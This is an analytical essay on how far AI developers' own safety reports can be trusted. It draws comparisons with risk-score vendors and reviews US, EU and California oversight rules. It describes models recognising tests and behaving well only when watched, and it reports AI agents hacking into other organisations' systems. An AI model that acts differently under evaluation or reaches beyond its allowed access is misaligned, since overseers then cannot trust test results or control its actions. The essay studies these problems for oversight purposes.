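One reason for caution about a developer's own safety report is that finding a serious flaw may force the developer to delay a product while its rivals release theirs. The developer also designs the tests, runs them, writes the report and decides what to leave out of the public version. Vendors of risk scores were in a similar position. Epic, for instance, kept the evidence for its sepsis model's accuracy on a website that only customers could open.

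It is hard to say how much this should lower confidence in a developer's own safety report. Medical risk models performed only slightly worse in independent tests than in their developers' own, while violence risk tools performed considerably worse. Safety evaluations leave far more to the tester's judgement than published medical formulas do, including which situations to put a model in, how hard to push it and what counts as misbehaviour. This is only a weak reason to expect the larger gap, because the gap was just as large for violence tools that left little to judgement.

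Reviews also go out of date quickly. Within weeks of METR's October review, Anthropic published a system card for a newer model. AI reviewers are much faster than the outsiders who took years to test Epic's second sepsis model thoroughly, but the models they review change faster still. An old review remains useful if the new model resembles the old one, and developers could help by stating which earlier findings they think still apply.

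The problem is worse for AI models than for risk scores because developers' most important safety claims are that a model can't or doesn't do something, whereas a vendor claims that its product can do something, such as find patients with sepsis. If a tester carelessly mixed up patients' records, a sepsis score's AUC would move towards 0.5 and embarrass the vendor. Giving an AI model a broken tool in a test of hacking ability would also lower its score, but that result would be reassuring. Some mistakes make risk scores look better too, as leakage did for Epic's. But almost anything that weakens a test will support the claim that a model can't or doesn't do something, so developers need to show that their tests would have found the danger if it existed.

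### What a thousand clean runs rule out

Even a well-designed test can't rule out failures that are rare enough. Suppose a model fails in some serious way in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This usual upper limit is the failure rate p at which all n runs would be clean only 5% of the time. The chance of n clean runs is about e^(−np), and setting that to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3.

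A thousand clean runs are consistent with any failure rate from zero to 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower that upper limit to one failure in a million uses, a developer would need about three million clean runs. That may be practical for a short automated test with a clear pass mark, but hardly for one in which an agent works for hours and an expert reads the transcript.

Runs are often not independent, either. A developer might get its thousand runs by repeating 25 scenarios 40 times each. If failure depends entirely on the scenario, the repeats add nothing, and up to about 11% of similar scenarios could still make the model fail. Readers therefore need the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs.

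Evaluators choose situations where a model is more likely to fail. If failures are ten times as common in tests as in ordinary use, 1,000 test runs without a failure suggest an ordinary rate of at most about 300 in a million, rather than 3,000. Nobody knows the real multiple, though, and it could be below one for dangers that no one thought to test.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a patient's blood pressure doesn't depend on whether anyone is evaluating the sepsis score. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported signs of this problem, known as evaluation awareness, in their November 2026 system cards.

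The effect on behaviour is what readers need to know. Take a worst case, in which a model recognises a share a of its tests, behaves perfectly in all of them, and otherwise acts as it would in real use. Only the unrecognised runs then count as evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate becomes

3 / (n × (1 − a)).

If the model detects that it is being tested in 90% of 1,000 runs, a result with no failures provides only as much evidence as 100 runs. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to 3%, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses.

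The worst case may be far from the truth. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway, and a model that often mistakes real work for a test would behave well during real work too. Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, evaluators told the models that they were in a simulation. Models that believed this might have been more careful if they had known the targets were real.

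Developers could reduce the uncertainty by running the same tasks in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one, and publishing the difference in results. A small difference would be somewhat reassuring but not conclusive, because a model might recognise the realistic version as a test too, without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Disasters leave no data

One hospital had enough sepsis cases in under a year to show that the AUC Epic reported for its model was too high there. The catastrophes that AI developers assess in their risk reports have not happened, and even ten years without one would barely help anyone tell a 1% annual risk from a 3% annual risk. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% at the lower risk and 74% at the higher. Developers also replace their models within months, so no model would be in use that long.

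Near misses are more useful because there are more of them. A model that gets into another organisation's systems may do no lasting damage, but it has passed a barrier that its developer expected to hold. If developers counted such events consistently and reported how much people had used the models, outsiders could see whether the rate was rising. Estimating catastrophic risk from near misses would still take judgement, since the faults behind small incidents may not be the ones that would cause a large one.

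### Why AI developers may deserve more trust

The comparison with risk scores is unfair to AI developers in some ways, most importantly because outsiders can often test AI models themselves. ProPublica needed a public records request to test COMPAS, and The Markup could test PredPol only because of an unsecured server. Anyone with an account can give tasks to a released AI model and see the results without waiting two years for an outcome. Gray Swan, for example, didn't need any agency's records to compare how often 20 models cheated.

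Independent evaluation works for some safety claims but not others. An outsider can measure how often a released model cheats or helps with a dangerous request. Outsiders have much more difficulty finding out what the model can do with its safeguards removed, how a stronger unreleased model behaves inside the company, or whether the company's monitoring would catch it misbehaving. For all of these, they depend on access that the developer grants. Their clean results also have the same limits as the developer's, since 1,000 runs can miss rare failures no matter who conducts them, and a model may recognise an outsider's test too.

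Developers also publish far more than most score vendors did. Chicago's police kept their formula secret and Michigan's agency never gave an accuracy figure, while Anthropic's long August risk report listed weaknesses in its own argument. The report's length doesn't show that its claims are right, and METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring because of what the company withheld. But disclosure gives critics more to examine, so a reader who only counts published criticisms will be hardest on the company that discloses the most.

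Safety staff may also lose more by missing a danger than the sellers of risk scores did. When COMPAS overrated a defendant's risk, the defendant suffered the consequences. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could ruin its developer and harm the developer's own employees, and a safety researcher who missed the warning signs would have failed at the job. This difference is easy to overstate, because delaying a release hurts the developer immediately, while a disaster is uncertain and would mostly harm other people. Safety staff also may not have the final say over the report.

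Vendors' claims about risk scores did not always fail independent evaluation. Epic's score for predicting deterioration in ward patients performed about as well in outside tests as the company had said.

On balance, the comparison is strongest for claims that only the developer can check. A developer's figure for how often a released model misbehaves deserves about as much trust as a vendor's AUC from a competent study. It is probably close, though it may be somewhat flattering, and other people can repeat the test. A claim that an unreleased model has no hidden dangerous abilities is more like the claims in Epic's confidential document, but outsiders have no equivalent of new patients to test it on.

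### How far a pass should move a reader

Some arithmetic shows how much difference a safety test should make. Suppose someone thinks, before reading the report, that there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, and that 95% of safe models would pass the developer's test. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The value of a pass then depends on how often an unsafe model would pass as well. If unsafe models pass half the time,

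P(safe | pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.88.

The same calculation for a stricter test, and for a model that fails, gives these results:

| Share of unsafe models that pass | Chance the model is safe after a pass | Chance the model is safe after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 29% |
| 10% | 97% | 18% |

Passing the weak test reduces the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 12%, while passing the strict one reduces it to about 3%. The difference comes from how often an unsafe model would pass each test. A developer can fill hundreds of pages with tests and results without estimating that rate.

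One way to estimate how much weight a developer's safety report can bear is to deliberately train some models to misbehave, mix them with ordinary ones, and give them all to testers who don't know which are which. The estimate would be rough, because planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, but it would still be much better than no estimate.

The reader's prior confidence that the model is safe also matters. A reader who starts at 50% reaches only 66% after the model passes the weak test and 90% after it passes the strict one. Two people who agree about everything in a report can therefore still disagree about whether the company should release the model.

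A developer's report of bad safety results needs less skepticism than a report of good ones. Safe models rarely fail in this example, so failing even the weak test lowers the chance that the model is safe from 80% to 29%. Developers also have little reason to invent failures. Claims that a model is dangerously capable are an exception, because they also serve as advertising.

### Matching remedies to causes

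Fixing the criteria in advance would limit a developer's freedom to choose flattering ones. Suppose a developer can keep revising and rerunning the strict test until the model passes, and each attempt is independent. An unsafe model with a 10% chance of passing each attempt has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten. A reader who learned only that the model had passed within ten attempts should be 86% confident that it is safe, slightly less than after a single pass on the weak test.

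Engineers look harder for faults in a test that a model fails, so a developer's safety report can be too favorable even if nobody cheats. The remedy is to publish the measure and the pass mark before the test, keep the test items private if necessary, and report every attempt. A developer may also have a good reason to change a threshold between reports, as Anthropic did for automated AI research. It can then give its results under both the old and new thresholds.

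Letting reviewers see unreleased evidence addresses the developer's control of the data. Some of that evidence must stay secret, but a reviewer can still tell the public whether it made the developer's conclusion more or less convincing, as METR did.

An auditor chosen by the developer has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for another contract, however much access it has. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. The main objection is that few people can do the work. In 2025, California Assembly staff still called AI auditors a "nascent industry". A poor auditor assigned by a regulator could easily be less useful than a good one chosen by the developer.

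Incident reports would supply some of the missing outcome data if they covered near misses. Penalties for false or unsupported claims would directly change developers' incentives.

### Workado's 98%

A small American case shows how such a penalty can work. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, accused Workado of falsely advertising that its detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The FTC put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%.

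Workado took the AI model behind its detector from Hugging Face, which hosts publicly available models, rather than building or training its own, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*. The model's original developers had trained it only on academic writing, and the 53% came from their own tests on other kinds of text. Like the sellers of several risk scores, Workado had applied a system to material unlike the data it was built on.

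The comparison with a coin toss is weak because it ignores false positives. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the 53% as the share of non-academic AI-written text that the model classified correctly, which is its sensitivity. A coin toss would catch about half of that text, but it would also wrongly flag about half of all human writing. If the detector rarely flagged human writing, it was much better than a coin toss. Even so, it missed nearly half of the AI-written text, which falls far short of what Workado advertised.

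The commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing, and the terms the FTC lists do not include a fine. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence before it makes any claim about how well its detection products work. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it within a day of making the claim. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

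The useful idea for AI safety is that a company must already have evidence for a claim when it makes it. Under a similar rule, a developer that called a model safe would have to keep the supporting tests and describe them publicly, so people could challenge the claim without waiting for a disaster.

The rule would be harder to apply to safety reports than to Workado, because a claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" is harder to test than a claim of 98% accuracy. Even for ordinary performance claims, the standards for competent and reliable evidence were still being developed, according to Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025). Heavy penalties could also make matters worse by leading companies to publish less.

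### The White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. It asks each company to set up internal controls on its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

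The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies agreed to in December:

| By the end of | Each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to check the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
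| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have independent board members review its compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, and the four commitments do not include publishing the findings.

The auditor's question is also narrow. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Whether they are good enough is a different question. The vendor of Michigan's fraud system maintained that the system had worked as the state intended, and it might well have passed such an audit.

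### The EU's code of practice

The European Union relies more on its regulators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose certain information directly to regulators, whereas California requires similar disclosures to be public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act.

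Developers of the most capable models who sign the safety part of the code agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's most serious risks, to report serious incidents, and to bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

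The code therefore has an advantage over the accord, because it gives a public authority evidence that ordinary readers don't get. But developers still choose their own evaluators. They don't have to publish their full reports, and they have to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Outside researchers may never see enough to tell whether the regulator has judged well.

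### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) makes more of the developer's own account public. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

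SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redacted material supported the published conclusion. Outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally. The company sends summaries of its risk assessments for those models to a state office, and the public doesn't see them.

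ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, objects that the law sets no minimum standard and has no systematic way to verify compliance. A company could publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a commitment later by publishing a new framework, though the law requires it to publish its reasons within 30 days.

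The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version required independent audits every year from 2030, a start date meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed the requirement. The audits would have checked whether a company had followed its own safety protocol, so they would not have answered ARI's objection about minimum standards. California has since adopted other laws on independent audits, which the governor's office describes as setting the country's first standards for third-party audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026).

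SB 53 penalizes a developer for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The exception is fair to honest companies, but it limits the ban. Many of the errors in the risk-score cases were probably honest, so a ban with this exception might not have covered them. Staff of the California Assembly note that legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue for each violation.

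The law protects employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers. This makes safety staff who disagree with a published report more likely to tell someone. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, although contractors can also witness safety problems.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But legislators narrowed several categories to events that cause harm, so developers need not report many near misses. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents, and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. The state is investigating the break-in at Hugging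 Face anyway, and the attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 a state office must produce an annual summary of them with the companies' names removed. The summary will show legislators whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers won't be able to use it to check a particular developer's safety report.

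New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has a separate framework for vetting such models before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans in August to publish it. If a developer says its model passed a federal review, the public can't tell what the model had to do to pass.
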